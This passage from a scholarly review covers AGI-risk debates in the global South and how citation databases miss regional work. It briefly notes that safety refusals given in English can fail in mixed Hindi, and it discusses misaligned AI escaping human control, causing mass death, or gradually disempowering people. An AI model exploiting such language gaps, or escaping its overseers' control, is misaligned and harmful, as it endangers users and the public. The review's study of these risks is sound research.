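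None of this work is about AGI, and the evidence comes from one group's studies, so independent replication would strengthen it. The work still bears on AGI risk, because a model that refuses a request in English but grants it in mixed Hindi has not learned a general rule against harm. Developers who rely on safety training to control more capable systems need that training to hold in situations they did not test.

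*IndicSafe* (2026) extends such testing to twelve languages with more than 1.2 billion native speakers. Native speakers translated a set of English requests into each language, trying to keep the intention as well as the literal meaning. The languages include Urdu, Bengali and Nepali, which people speak in Pakistan, Bangladesh and Nepal, but not Sinhala, the main language of Sri Lanka.

The South Asian scholarship described above comes from India or draws on Indian traditions, so it doesn't represent the rest of the region. It is unclear whether scholars in Pakistan, Bangladesh, Sri Lanka and Nepal have written much about AGI. Finding out would require searching those countries' own journals.

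## Should poorer countries worry about existential risk from AI?

Scholars across the four regions disagree about whether they should worry about human extinction. Some, like Ugar in Johannesburg, think talking about it takes attention and money from people AI already harms. Others think poorer countries have more to lose from advanced AI than rich ones do. Some recent papers treat today's inequality and a future loss of human control as parts of one process.

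### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

In *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, Singh and Vale apply the word "existential" to dangers that people in poorer countries already face. Both were doctoral researchers, in Edinburgh and Leiden, and the AI Now Institute published their essay in a lexicon of alternative ways to talk about AI. They point out that the damage from a hazard depends on who is exposed to it and how well they can cope, so a shock that one society absorbs can ruin another.

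Their examples are military, economic and environmental. The United States and Israel have used partly autonomous weapons in the Middle East and Africa, and a United Nations panel described the use of such weapons against retreating forces in Libya. Chatbots may take over call-centre work in the Philippines and leave many people without an income. Mining for computer hardware and dumping electronic waste do the most damage where environmental agencies are weak.

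Singh and Vale argue that these dangers are as large and as morally significant as those feared from superintelligence. Their evidence doesn't establish this. Some of it, including a 2012 report on civilian casualties, concerns drones that people fly by remote control. The comparison also depends on the probability of extinction, which they never give. About eight billion people are alive, so a 1 per cent chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, far more than drones have caused. If the chance is one in a million, the expected toll is 8,000, and present harms could easily be worse.

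They explain the appeal of superintelligence with a term from the researcher Karin Kuhlemann, who calls a risk "sexy" when it is sudden, easy to picture, related to technology and clearly within an academic field. Discarded phones that slowly poison a suburb of Delhi meet few of these criteria. The criteria may explain why people pay more attention to some dangers than others, but a risk can meet all of them and still be real.

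In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025), who works at the University of Tunis, does argue about how likely an existential catastrophe is. He notes that the mathematician I. J. Good predicted runaway machine self-improvement in 1965 and that nobody had observed it by November 2025. He adds that annual spending on AI research rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

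But models that already answer about 90% of an exam's questions correctly cannot gain another 16 points. El Louadi's argument from absence is also weaker now, because AI systems do a growing share of the research at leading laboratories. He is inconsistent on the subject too, since he accepts in his 2025 paper with Ben Romdhane that AI could end humanity.

El Louadi thinks talk of extinction has three bad effects. It directs money to governing machines that don't exist, lets large companies pose as the only credible guardians and escape competition and privacy law, and leads the public to accept present harms in order to avoid an apocalypse. Furtado and Evangelista make a similar charge against AI companies, and Dönmez also thinks people fear the wrong thing. El Louadi calls these effects observable but doesn't measure any of them.

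Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of the claim in three experiments with 10,800 people. Participants read five news headlines about AI catastrophes, about present harms such as bias, or about benefits, while a control group read none. Everyone then rated several outcomes of AI.

Reading about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. It did not lower the same rating for present harms, which people considered more likely throughout. But in the second experiment, readers of the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for multiple tests. There was no such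 drop in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants instead of 3,000.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes too far in treating these experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". All the participants lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, and they gave opinions rather than money. A group working on biased software in Nairobi could lose a grant even if American readers stayed just as worried about bias. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

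In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) consider whether talk of extinction distracts institutions from AI's present problems. For each supposed effect of this talk, such as hype or legislation focused on future systems, they ask whether it exists, whether the talk caused it and whether it would crowd out work on those problems. California's governor, for example, signed laws against deepfakes and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk, the opposite of what we would expect if the talk were a distraction. Swoboda and colleagues also report that organisations working on AI ethics continued to attract funding.

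Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are possible, since removing bias from training data might do nothing to prevent extinction. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which has an interest in the answer, but the examples are easy to check. Most come from the United States and Britain, however. A trade-off is more likely in a ministry where three people handle all AI work, but nobody seems to have looked for one there.

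Extinction may not even compete strongly for attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about it have not mobilised the public for long, and that people become more concerned when they hear about more personal threats, such as losing a job. For now, the distraction argument is doubtful when applied to American and British opinion, and no one has tested whether it holds for budgets in the four regions.

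### Six reasons to care

Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, make the fullest case on the other side. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, published the paper. Its authors have close ties to the safety community: Abungu coordinates the ILINA Program and is affiliated with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. By "highly capable AI" they mean systems, perhaps five to ten years away when they wrote, that outperform people at a wide range of economically useful tasks. They give six reasons:

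1. **Income.** Many poorer countries compete by offering cheap labour, in factories or in services such as telemarketing. If AI and robots do this work for less, foreign companies will take it back home and these countries will lose export income.
2. **War.** Africa had more than 50 conflicts between non-state groups in 2017 alone. Autonomous weapons reduce the number of soldiers an attacker loses, which makes war easier to start. A country need not be able to build such weapons to suffer from them, because foreign powers often arm the sides in a civil war.
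3. **Dictatorship.** AI agents could watch dissidents without a break, and automated forces would be less likely than soldiers to refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Where courts and data protection are weak, citizens would have few defences.
4. **Manipulation.** Surveys find that people in Brazil, India and South Africa trust AI more than people in rich countries do. Lower levels of education may also make it harder to recognise manipulation.
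5. **Culture.** Developers train models largely on Western text and adjust them to the preferences of particular raters. If businesses and governments everywhere adopt these systems, they will also import the values.
6. **Mass death.** The last reason is the standard argument, in which a misaligned system could kill very many people, possibly everyone.

The evidence for these reasons is uneven. The point about education relies on studies of who believes false information, and their findings may not apply to a machine that has personal information about its user. On culture, Abungu and colleagues doubt that training a model further on local data would change its basic values. But Varshney warns that further training can undo a model's alignment, which suggests that those values are less fixed than Abungu and colleagues think.

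The dangers of repression and extinction also come from different kinds of AI. Abungu and colleagues acknowledge that a dictator needs AI that obeys him. Mass death would come from AI that nobody can control. Better alignment would therefore reduce the danger of extinction but could make repression easier.

Only the reason about mass death directly concerns extinction, and it applies to rich countries as much as to poor ones, because weak courts and cheap labour make no difference if everyone dies. Abungu and colleagues reply that such deaths would be especially unjust in countries that neither built the technology nor gained most from it. They add that many communities in these countries value care for future generations, whom extinction would prevent from existing. These are good reasons to object, but the special vulnerability of poorer countries supports the other five worries much better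 than this one.

It is also unclear what these countries could do. Abungu and colleagues expect national bans to fail because people can get round them with virtual private networks and the data centres may be abroad. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) describes the same weakness in Latin America, where public and consumer systems run on computers and models that foreign organisations control. Abungu and colleagues therefore recommend expert study groups, national policies on highly capable AI and coalitions that put pressure on companies and Western governments. They tell countries to use whatever leverage they have but hardly say what it is. That leverage could include minerals, sites for data centres and votes at the United Nations.

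A study group costs little and need not replace work on present harms. Muggah (2025), a co-founder of the Igarapé Institute, a Brazilian think tank, discusses deepfakes, lost jobs, biased credit scoring and AGI in one short bulletin, *An Inflection Point in the AI Race*. He also calls alignment research severely underfunded.

### From exploitation to irrelevance

Present harms from AI may also lead to an existential catastrophe. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage from existing AI can make other existential risks worse. The theory of gradual disempowerment makes a stronger claim, that the accumulated damage is itself the catastrophe.

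Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but perhaps more because these institutions depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so neither can neglect people completely. Once AI does the work better and more cheaply, this protection disappears. People stop earning wages, and governments can fund themselves by taxing AI companies.

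Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, which lives on oil or similar income and can ignore its citizens. The state could respond by paying everyone an income, but people would then depend on a state that no longer depends on them. They might stay comfortable but lose their influence or, worse, AI systems might outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. Either could happen even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

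Dependency theorists, whose ideas took shape in Latin America in the mid-twentieth century, argue that the world economy keeps poor countries poor. They reject the view that these countries are simply at an earlier stage of the path that rich ones followed. In their account, poor countries export raw materials, import more valuable manufactured goods and rely on technology that foreigners own. Khauaja (2026), in *La IA en el Sur Global*, applies the theory to AI. Workers in countries such as Brazil label data for low pay, companies in rich countries turn the data into products, and the poorer countries buy those products.

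In both theories, people lose control of their future without an invasion or a coup. The loss compounds, because those who fall behind have less money and power to help them catch up. Local elites may go along with the process because they gain from it.

The theories differ on whether the people who lose out from AI will still be needed. According to Khauaja, rich countries must keep poor ones technologically backward because they want cheap labour and data, which gives workers and governments in poor countries something to withhold. Kulveit and colleagues fear a world in which nobody needs their labour or data, so a strike would achieve nothing. Data labelling offers an early test. If demand for it lasts as AI improves, dependency theory fits better, but if AI systems take it over, poorer countries may go from being exploited to being excluded. *Where does AI come from?* (2025) describes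 a more hopeful account, in which offshore work lets poorer countries move up to better-paid stages of production.

Dependency theory also exposes a weak point in the theory of gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues consider present institutions "fairly aligned" with what people want, citing a customer who can reliably buy coffee. They admit in a footnote that the coffee supply chain has problems. A coffee picker might reply that the world economy never served them well, and that rich countries are only now starting to fear what poor ones have long experienced.

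### The Invisibility Hypothesis in Brazil

*The Invisibility Hypothesis* (Lechuga López and Lara, 2026) describes how people could become irrelevant before any machine can do their jobs. It calls a person "machine-legible" if AI systems can verify who she is, trace her transactions and measure her work. As these systems take over decisions about credit, insurance, contracts and public programmes, they will favour legible people, and informal workers and small producers will lose access however skilled they are. Exclusion then reinforces itself, because someone who can't get a loan or a contract produces fewer of the records that would help her get one later.

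Suppose a woman in Recife, in north-eastern Brazil, sells lunches from her kitchen for cash. In the best case, which Lechuga López and Lara call the utopia, where she lives stops mattering. AI gives her the medical, legal and business advice that a rich family in São Paulo gets, and her children have an equally good tutor. Local researchers can use the same scientific tools as a laboratory in California. Brazil skips stages of development that took other countries decades.

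This would require reliable electricity, affordable access and public services that can act on the advice, such as clinics that stock the medicine a patient needs after a diagnosis. Lechuga López and Lara acknowledge that intelligence cannot remove every bottleneck, yet their utopia relies on AI to repair weak and corrupt institutions. Access might come as charity, like the $200 million programme for poorer countries that Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced in May 2026. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* warns that such help may create another form of dependency.

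In the worst case, AI does the data labelling and call-centre work that foreign companies now buy from Brazil, and then most other work as well. Brazil still has land, iron ore and oil, but machines extract them and few Brazilians earn anything from it. People who lose their wages stop buying lunch from local vendors. The government lives on resource income, and Brazil becomes the rentier state that Kulveit and colleagues describe. A small elite with capital and foreign connections does well.

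Automation would cause this collapse only alongside a political failure, in which the state stops needing its citizens and no longer fears them. Foreign companies would still need the government's permission to mine, and Brazilians could vote for a government that taxed the mines and shared the money. Abungu and colleagues worry about automated repression, which explains how a government could ignore more than 200 million people.

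Lechuga López and Lara expect something between these extremes. A bank's software finds no record of the woman's sales and refuses her a loan for a second stove, so her business stays small and unrecorded. Brazil already has a partial remedy in Pix, the central bank's instant payment system, which gives even a street vendor a record of sales. But even with that record, the software may reject her because her income is low, and a repressive government could use the same record to watch her.

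The paper gives no direct evidence that automated decisions exclude more people than human ones did. Its maps show income, corruption and population, none of which measures legibility. Lenders could also use AI to assess people whom banks have always refused. A good first test would be to compare loans to informal workers before and after a bank automates its decisions.

### Facts, priorities and the word "existential"

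Several of these disputes are about facts. Researchers could check whether ministries, universities and donors in the four regions spent less on present harms after extinction became a prominent topic in 2023. They could also track the demand for data workers. How likely advanced AI is to escape human control is also a factual question, but governments have to act before anyone knows the answer.

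People who agree on all the facts could still have different priorities. A minister with money for one team might have to choose between protecting call-centre workers now and reducing a small risk to everyone. She might also prefer a problem her country can solve alone to one that depends on Washington and Beijing. Gwagwa and Mollema question whether existential risk should come first, though they don't dismiss it. One of them has accused the wealthy people who promote this concern of "remaining ignorant of actual suffering".

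Singh and Vale disagree with Bostrom partly about what "existential" means. They suggest that "flawed realisation", his term for a technological maturity that is dismal beyond repair, should cover a world that avoids a hostile superintelligence but leaves poorer countries in misery and ecological collapse. The term would apply only if the damage were permanent, which they do not show. An attack that destroys a village is terrible under any definition and ends that community's existence, but it is not an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense.

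The worst case in the Invisibility Hypothesis is the permanent exclusion of people in poorer countries. Most people live in these countries, so this would be a drastic and lasting loss of most of humanity's prospects. Safety researchers who accept Bostrom's definition of existential risk should already count it as one.

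## Which databases and surveys record this work?

Many safety researchers would look for an argument from Tehran or Recife in a database. Web of Science and Scopus, the two main commercial citation indexes, cover only selected journals. OpenAlex, a free index that the non-profit OurResearch launched in 2022, is meant to include everything. Google Scholar has even broader coverage of some kinds of journal, but researchers can't download its data, which makes it awkward for surveying a whole field. A survey that relies on one of these indexes will miss any article the index omits.

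### From a university journal to a search result

Suppose a philosopher in Peru publishes an essay in Spanish on superintelligence in her university's journal. The journal is free for authors and readers, and it runs on Open Journal Systems (OJS), free publishing software that tens of thousands of journals use. A safety researcher in Oxford might never find the essay.

The journal may not give it a digital object identifier (DOI), a permanent code for an article. Most journals that use DOIs register them with an organisation called Crossref. *On the Open Road to Universal Indexing* (Chavarro, Alperin and Willinsky, 2025) puts the cost at about $300 a year plus $1 per article. The journals in the study use Open Journal Systems, a publishing platform, and publish about 15 items a year on average. A typical one would therefore pay about $315 a year, or $21 per item, with no fees from authors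 or readers to cover it. Crossref waives this cost for journals in low-income countries through a special programme, but Peru's income is too high for its journals to qualify.

Crossref is one of OpenAlex's main sources, so journals without Crossref DOIs are much harder to find there. OpenAlex included about 97% of the OJS journals that used Crossref DOIs, but only 41% of those that had none and were not listed in Scopus or the Directory of Open Access Journals. Chavarro and colleagues also built a statistical model of which journals use Crossref DOIs. Outside Indonesia, which has far more OJS journals than any other country, a journal that shares its copy of the software with at least two others has an estimated 44% chance of using them. For a journal that shares with fewer, the estimate is 29% if it was founded before 2021 and 17% if it was founded in 2021 or later. The model is right about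 70% of the time, so these are rough estimates. They suggest that a small philosophy review with no technical staff is at a disadvantage even in a country that can afford the fee.

The essay may have a DOI but poor metadata, meaning the information a journal supplies to databases, such as the title, abstract, authors, their universities and the works cited. Alonso-Álvarez and van Eck (2024), in *Coverage and metadata completeness and accuracy of African research publications in OpenAlex*, found that OpenAlex contained more African publications than Scopus, Web of Science or African Journals Online, but that affiliations, references and funders were often missing or incomplete. Records were much better for publications that Scopus and Web of Science also covered. A count by country will leave the author out of Peru's total if her university is missing, and she will appear to have cited nobody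 if her references are missing.

An English abstract can help English-speaking researchers find a paper written in another language, but it can also lead a database to label the paper as English. Until recently, OpenAlex used software to guess an article's language from its abstract, or from its title if it had no abstract. In *Evaluating the Linguistic Coverage of OpenAlex*, Céspedes, Kozlowski and colleagues (2024) checked 5,747 articles by hand and estimated that 14.7% of OpenAlex's articles had the wrong language label. OpenAlex labeled 75% of its articles as English, but the true share was about 68%. Labels for Spanish and Portuguese were right more than 90% of the time, which they attribute partly to Latin America's good public databases.

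OpenAlex also labelled some English articles as being in other languages. *Investigating Document Type, Language, Publication Year, and Author Count Discrepancies* (2025) examined articles that Web of Science listed as English but OpenAlex listed as another language. Most of those that OpenAlex labelled as Spanish, Portuguese or Turkish were in English. Labelling errors distort counts of publications by language, but they have little effect on phrase searches. A Spanish essay mislabelled as English still turns up if its abstract contains the words "existential risk".

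A search for "existential risk" would probably miss a Spanish essay that has no English abstract, because the Spanish phrase is *riesgo existencial*. The researcher would have to search in Spanish, or for a name or title that the essay shares with English-language work. Even a Spanish search in Web of Science or Scopus would miss the essay unless the index had accepted its journal, and most journals that use Open Journal Systems (OJS) are in neither.

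### How many journals do the indexes cover?

Khanna, Ball and colleagues (2022), in *Recalibrating the scope of scholarly publishing*, looked for 25,671 active OJS journals in a range of indexes. All four researchers have ties to the project that develops the software. They matched some indexes by ISSN, the standard number that identifies a journal, which only 22,809 of the journals had in usable form. The percentages therefore have different bases:

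| Index | Date checked | OJS journals found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web of Science | April 2022 | 279 | 1.2% of 22,809 |
| Scopus | January 2021 | 1,646 | 7.2% of 22,809 |
| Dimensions | January 2022 | 12,435 | 54.5% of 22,809 |
| OpenAlex | May 2022 | 16,366 | 63.8% of 25,671 |
| Google Scholar | June 2022 | 22,679 | 88.3% of 25,671 |
| Latindex (Latin America, the Caribbean, Spain and Portugal) | June 2022 | 4,208 | 66.6% of the 6,319 from those countries |

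The paper's abstract gives 5.7% for Scopus, but the count of 1,646 journals supports the higher figure. With either figure, a search of only the two commercial indexes will miss more than 90% of these journals. Few of the missing journals are known frauds, since only about 1% appeared on each of two lists of "predatory" publishers.

Khanna and colleagues also report that 79.9% of the journals were in the global South. This figure is a poor guide to the four regions because 11,535 of the journals, or 45% of the total, were Indonesian. Without Indonesia, about 9,000 journals from the global South remain. Latin American and Caribbean states had 21% of the total and African states only 2.4%, or about 600 journals. The African count doesn't measure how much African scholars write, since they may publish in journals that don't use OJS, or abroad, as Gwagwa and Metz did.

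Chavarro and colleagues repeated the OpenAlex check with 47,625 journals, all with verified ISSNs, and found 33,654 of them (71%). They present this as an increase from 64%, but the increase may not be real. The earlier study found 16,366 journals, which were 64% of all the journals it checked but 72% of those with usable ISSNs. The 72% figure is the fairer comparison, so the share of journals in OpenAlex seems to have stayed about the same while the number of journals grew quickly.

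OpenAlex covers 71% of the journals, but its share of their articles could be much lower, because one article is enough for a journal to count as covered. The journals published about 2.96 million items from 2020 to 2023, and about 2.2 million of these listed a DOI. Of those DOIs, 1.84 million worked, and Crossref had registered 94% of the working ones. About 58% of all items therefore had a working Crossref DOI. OpenAlex takes most of its records for such articles from Crossref and finds some others elsewhere, so 58% is a reasonable rough estimate of its minimum coverage of articles.

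In the same study, OpenAlex included 74% of the journals that publish almost entirely in English, 64% of those that publish almost entirely in one other language, and 55% of those that use several languages but not English. These gaps are modest, given that about a quarter of the English-language journals were missing too. Coverage was about 70% in both high-income and middle-income countries but 47% in low-income countries, which had only 165 journals between them.

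Since these studies, OpenAlex has rewritten its system. The new version, launched in November 2025, has 190 million more works, many of them from university repositories and from DataCite, another DOI agency. OpenAlex also improved its language detection and now identifies many more works as non-English. Haupka (2026), in *Walden*, compared journal articles from 2018 to 2024 in the old and new versions and found more references in the new one, but only a slight change in the number of articles. Much of the new material is datasets, software and repository records, so the rewrite may have improved the quality of existing records more than the coverage of missing journals.

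### Regional differences

Maddi, Maisonobe and Boukacem-Zeghmouri (2024), in *Geographical and Disciplinary Coverage of Open Access Journals*, used a directory of 62,701 free-to-read journals, including those that don't run on OJS. OpenAlex included 34,217 of them, Scopus 7,351 and Web of Science 6,157. To compare regions, they divided each region's share of the journals in a database by its share of the directory, so a score of 1 means the two shares are equal. Oceania, for example, scored 4.30 in Web of Science and 1.46 in OpenAlex.

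South American journals scored above 1 in both Scopus and OpenAlex, but below 1 in Web of Science. African journals were as under-represented in OpenAlex as in Web of Science. An African journal is still more than five times as likely to be in OpenAlex, because the score compares shares rather than numbers of journals, and OpenAlex includes more than five times as many of the listed journals as Web of Science.

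A database can also cover a continent well overall but cover some subjects there poorly. *The open access coverage of OpenAlex, Scopus and Web of Science* (2024) reports that most Latin American authors in the social sciences and humanities who published in journals free to both authors and readers had articles that appeared in neither Scopus nor Web of Science. The Latin American articles on AGI discussed above come largely from philosophy, communication and management, so this finding probably describes them better than the average for all subjects.

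Latin America has had its own indexes since the 1990s. Two researchers at the National Autonomous University of Mexico helped found Latindex in 1997 to make the region's journals more visible. In 1998, they reported that journals from Latin America and the Caribbean made up 0.5% of those in Web of Science. *How the Global South is reshaping scholarly communication* (Debat, Okafor and colleagues, 2025) gives the sizes of the main collections in August 2025. SciELO, which Brazilian public agencies fund, had 1,654 journals and about 693,000 articles. Redalyc, based in Mexico, had 1,727 journals and over 782,000 articles. CLACSO, a network for the social sciences, had 1,060 journals and about 479,000 articles. A journal can belong to more than one collection, so these totals can't be added.

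Web of Science added SciELO's citation index to its platform in 2014, but *Regional and Global Science* (2015) treats it as separate from the Core Collection, the set of indexes that many people mean by "Web of Science". A researcher can therefore search only the Core Collection, find no Brazilian philosophy, and not realise that the SciELO index has to be selected separately.

African Journals Online had about 263,000 articles from 893 free-to-read journals, compared with roughly 600 African journals in the OJS study, although the dates and methods differ. India's Shodhganga holds about 620,000 theses from some 840 universities and would be a good place to look for Indian research on AGI that was never published as an article.

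Less is known about coverage of the Middle East and North Africa. Iran, Turkey and India have national citation indexes, and Arabic has its own, but none of the coverage studies described here measured them. Khanna and colleagues found OJS journals that publish in Persian, Arabic, Turkish, Urdu, Nepali and Sinhala. Scholars in Pakistan, Nepal and Sri Lanka could therefore write about AGI in local-language journals, whether or not they do.

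Poor coverage also makes articles look less cited than they are. The most-cited article that Khanna and colleagues could find in a Portuguese-language OJS journal had 1,408 citations in Google Scholar. They examined 94 of the citing works and found that other OJS journals had published 73 (78%) of them. An index that leaves out most OJS journals would miss most of these citations. The article is a translation of an essay by the Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben, so this example is better evidence of what Portuguese-speaking scholars read than of how often people cite them. Still, a low citation count in Scopus is weak evidence that a Brazilian article goes unread in Brazil.

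### How one survey went from 3,437 documents to 1,105

Jehn and colleagues used OpenAlex for the most thorough survey of existential risk research. Their search on 3 July 2024 found 3,437 documents with "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" in the title, the abstract or, where available, the full text.

Both phrases are English, so the search would find an article in another language only if it had an English abstract, or perhaps an English title in its list of references. The search also misses authors who discuss the danger in other terms, such as Çağatay, who writes about the singularity, and Dönmez, who writes about a "2025 syndrome". Jehn and colleagues accept this limit because they wanted to study research that places itself in the field, not everything relevant to it. The date excludes more recent work, including the articles by Furtado and Evangelista, Mahdizadeh and Banitamim,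 Eslami and Geraei, and Asplanato.

Next, they used bibliographic coupling to link documents with shared references. A shared reference adds less to each link if many documents cite it. If *n* documents in the collection cite a book, the book adds 1/*n* to the link between any two of them. Each document shares the book with *n* − 1 others, so the book adds (*n* − 1)/*n* to that document's total link strength. A book that 100 documents cite adds 0.99, one that two documents cite adds 0.5, and one that no other document cites adds nothing.

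Jehn and colleagues dropped documents with a total score below 2. An article that cites Bostrom's 2002 paper and two other well-known works on existential risk would score almost 3 and be kept, but one with thirty references that nobody else in the collection cites would score 0, however directly it discussed human extinction. A Brazilian article based on Vieira Pinto or an Iranian one based on Mesbah Yazdi could easily be dropped for this reason. Corrêa and Oliveira rely on Bostrom, Shulman and other authors whom the safety community knows, so their work would probably pass if OpenAlex had its references.

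The researchers removed the unconnected documents, roughly half of the total, along with the weakly linked ones and any cluster of five or fewer documents. They then read titles and abstracts and discarded eight clusters as irrelevant, such as those in which "existential risk" meant a danger to a single patient. After a closer reading, they discarded three more that had very few relevant documents. This left 1,105 documents, or 32% of the original set.

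Some filter was necessary, since many of the discarded documents were false hits, but this one favours work connected to an existing literature. A scholar who has worked out an argument from local sources is less likely to pass than one who has made a similar argument after reading the English-language literature. Missing or faulty reference lists, which African publications in OpenAlex often have, increase this bias.

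To guard against such losses, Jehn and colleagues looked through the unconnected documents by hand and discussed a small selection of them. The filter had removed a large group of documents criticizing the field, including a 2021 paper in which Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp objected to the field's reliance on technological solutions and called for more diversity and democracy. Kemp also co-wrote the survey. If the filter removed work by someone so well connected, it probably removed work by critics in Bogotá and Ankara too.

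The check could restore only documents that the search had found and that the people checking recognised as important. The survey doesn't report how many of the unconnected documents came from the four regions or were in languages other than English. Its discussion of AI names 28 works, including six that the researchers recovered by hand, but none of the regional articles described above. Most of those articles had little chance of being included because of their language, date or vocabulary. The exception is Oliveira and Corrêa's *Singularity and Coordination Problems*, a 2023 article in English that discusses existential risk at length. Its absence doesn't prove that the filter removed it, since the survey names only typical examples from the 1,105. Jehn and colleagues have published their data, so anyone can check whether it did.

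They report that authors in the United States and the United Kingdom contributed around 60% of the publications. Germany, Australia and Canada also contributed substantially, and the vast majority of authors were in countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Most OECD members are rich countries, but Mexico, Colombia, Chile, Costa Rica and Turkey are also members, so the OECD share doesn't show exactly how little came from the four regions.

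The 60% describes only the documents that passed the filters, and work from outside the United States and Britain was more likely to fail them. Sixty per cent of 1,105 is 663 documents. For that to be less than half of the total, the survey would have to have missed more than 221 relevant documents from other countries, even if it had missed none from the United States or Britain. It did miss American and British documents, including some that were recovered by hand. The two countries therefore probably lead research that uses these terms, but the 60% figure is too uncertain to measure how little the rest of the world has written.

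Jehn and colleagues consider the concentration of research in the leading countries a problem and suggest regional research centres and funding for scholars elsewhere. They also recommend the term "global catastrophic risk" over "existential risk", because fewer people use it to mean something else. Searches for it would return fewer irrelevant results but could miss more regional work, since scholars who cite Bostrom tend to use his term, "existential risk".

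### Other surveys

The Existential Risk Research Assessment (TERRA), a bibliography run by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, relies on Scopus. *Accumulating Evidence Using Crowdsourcing and Machine Learning* (Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues, 2024) reprints their 2020 description of the system. Each month it searches Scopus for a long list of English terms, including "human extinction", "doomsday" and "end of the world". A program trained on people's earlier decisions predicts which new publications are relevant, and volunteers check its choices before anything enters the bibliography. In the first ten months, 51 people screened 10,001 abstracts.

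TERRA's list of search terms is much broader than the two phrases Jehn and colleagues used. TERRA also searches reference lists for some of these terms, so it could find a Portuguese article that cites an English paper with "existential risk" in its title. But the article's journal must be in Scopus, which had only about 7% of the OJS journals. Shackelford and colleagues chose Scopus because it was the only database their software could search automatically, and they warn readers about this limit.

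The website of *The Existential Risk Research Assessment* (TERRA) mentions a plan to add other databases such as Web of Science. In the data from Maddi and colleagues, adding Web of Science to Scopus would bring in only about 1,900 more free-to-read journals, for a total of roughly 9,260, compared with 34,217 in OpenAlex. OpenAlex also supports automated searches, so the original reason for using Scopus no longer applies.

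TERRA's rules for human readers could also exclude some regional work. They rule out publications about "artistic, fictional, or religious works". This sensibly removes studies of disaster films and the Book of Revelation, but a hurried volunteer might use it to reject an essay that discusses AGI through the *Mahabharata*, even if the essay's main subject is how to control a dangerous technology. The program is then trained on such decisions, using only abstracts, so publications without an abstract are left out of its training.

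The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, counts the AI safety articles in a much larger collection, but includes only those with a title or abstract in English. Chinese policies have made it hard to obtain data on publications in Chinese, the most common language of research after English. ETO decided that with so little Chinese work available, it was better to limit the count to English. Spanish and Persian articles with no English title or abstract are therefore also left out, although the missing data was Chinese.

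Ashouri Kisomi and Parvizi's Persian article meets the language requirement because it has an English abstract, which is enough. It would still have to be in ETO's collection, and a computer model would have to classify it as AI safety. ETO defines AI safety so broadly that only a small part of the research it counts can be about AGI. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* lists data poisoning, gender bias and explainable machine learning among its themes, and reports about 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 for 2018 to 2023.

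ETO's *AI safety* page gives figures by country for 2019 to 2024. The United States is first, with 11,829 articles, and India is fifth, with 2,327. No other country in the four regions is in the top ten. India's output grew by 1,481% over the period, compared with 66% for the United States. On average, Indian articles had 13 citations and American ones 48. Part of this difference must be because so many of the Indian articles are recent and have had little time to be cited. India's high position also reflects the broad definition of AI safety, so the count does not show that India has more than two thousand papers on the loss of human control.

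Such counts depend heavily on method, as changes between editions show. In the edition for 2018 to 2023, American organisations contributed to 30% of about 45,000 articles, or roughly 13,500. In the next edition, they contributed to 11,829, or 21%. The American total should have risen, because the new edition replaced 2018 with 2024, a year in which the United States published much more. *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* explains that ETO had meanwhile improved its information on where authors work and changed how it classifies research. These changes probably account for most of the fall. If better data can remove so many articles from the count for the best-recorded country, figures for Nigeria or Peru deserve even less confidence.

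Researchers in this field have long relied on Scopus. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, adjusted their search terms until about 90% of the Scopus results were relevant, then used the same terms in Web of Science and Google Scholar. That check doesn't measure how much relevant work they missed. Azmi and colleagues used only Scopus to study what Africa and Latin America contribute. A better test would take a list of regional articles compiled by librarians or local scholars and count how many of them each database and survey contains.

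## Why do safety researchers rarely cite work they could find?

Gaps in indexes cannot explain why safety researchers overlook work they can already find. Oliveira and Corrêa wrote about existential risk in English, and *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* is a preprint on a server that safety researchers use every day. Researchers may prefer to cite work in their own language, from countries with a strong scientific reputation, or by people they know. Lower quality could also explain fewer citations, and little of the evidence on these preferences rules that out.

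Most papers get few citations wherever they come from. *Whose fairness?* (2026) found a median of 9 citations among 692 papers on bias in AI. The mean was 93.5 because a few famous papers received a very large share. A Brazilian article with five citations would not be unusual. Low citation counts for regional papers need a separate explanation only if similar papers from elsewhere are cited more.

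### Language

Pradier, Céspedes and Larivière (2025), in *A smack of all neighbouring languages*, examined 87.6 million articles and conference papers from 1990 to 2023 and the 1.48 billion references in them. English documents received 98.89% of the references.

Some of this simply reflects how much research is in English. To allow for that, Pradier and colleagues use a ratio that measures own-language preference, the tendency to cite work in one's own language more often than its share of publications predicts:

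own-language ratio = share of references to works in the same language ÷ that language's share of publications

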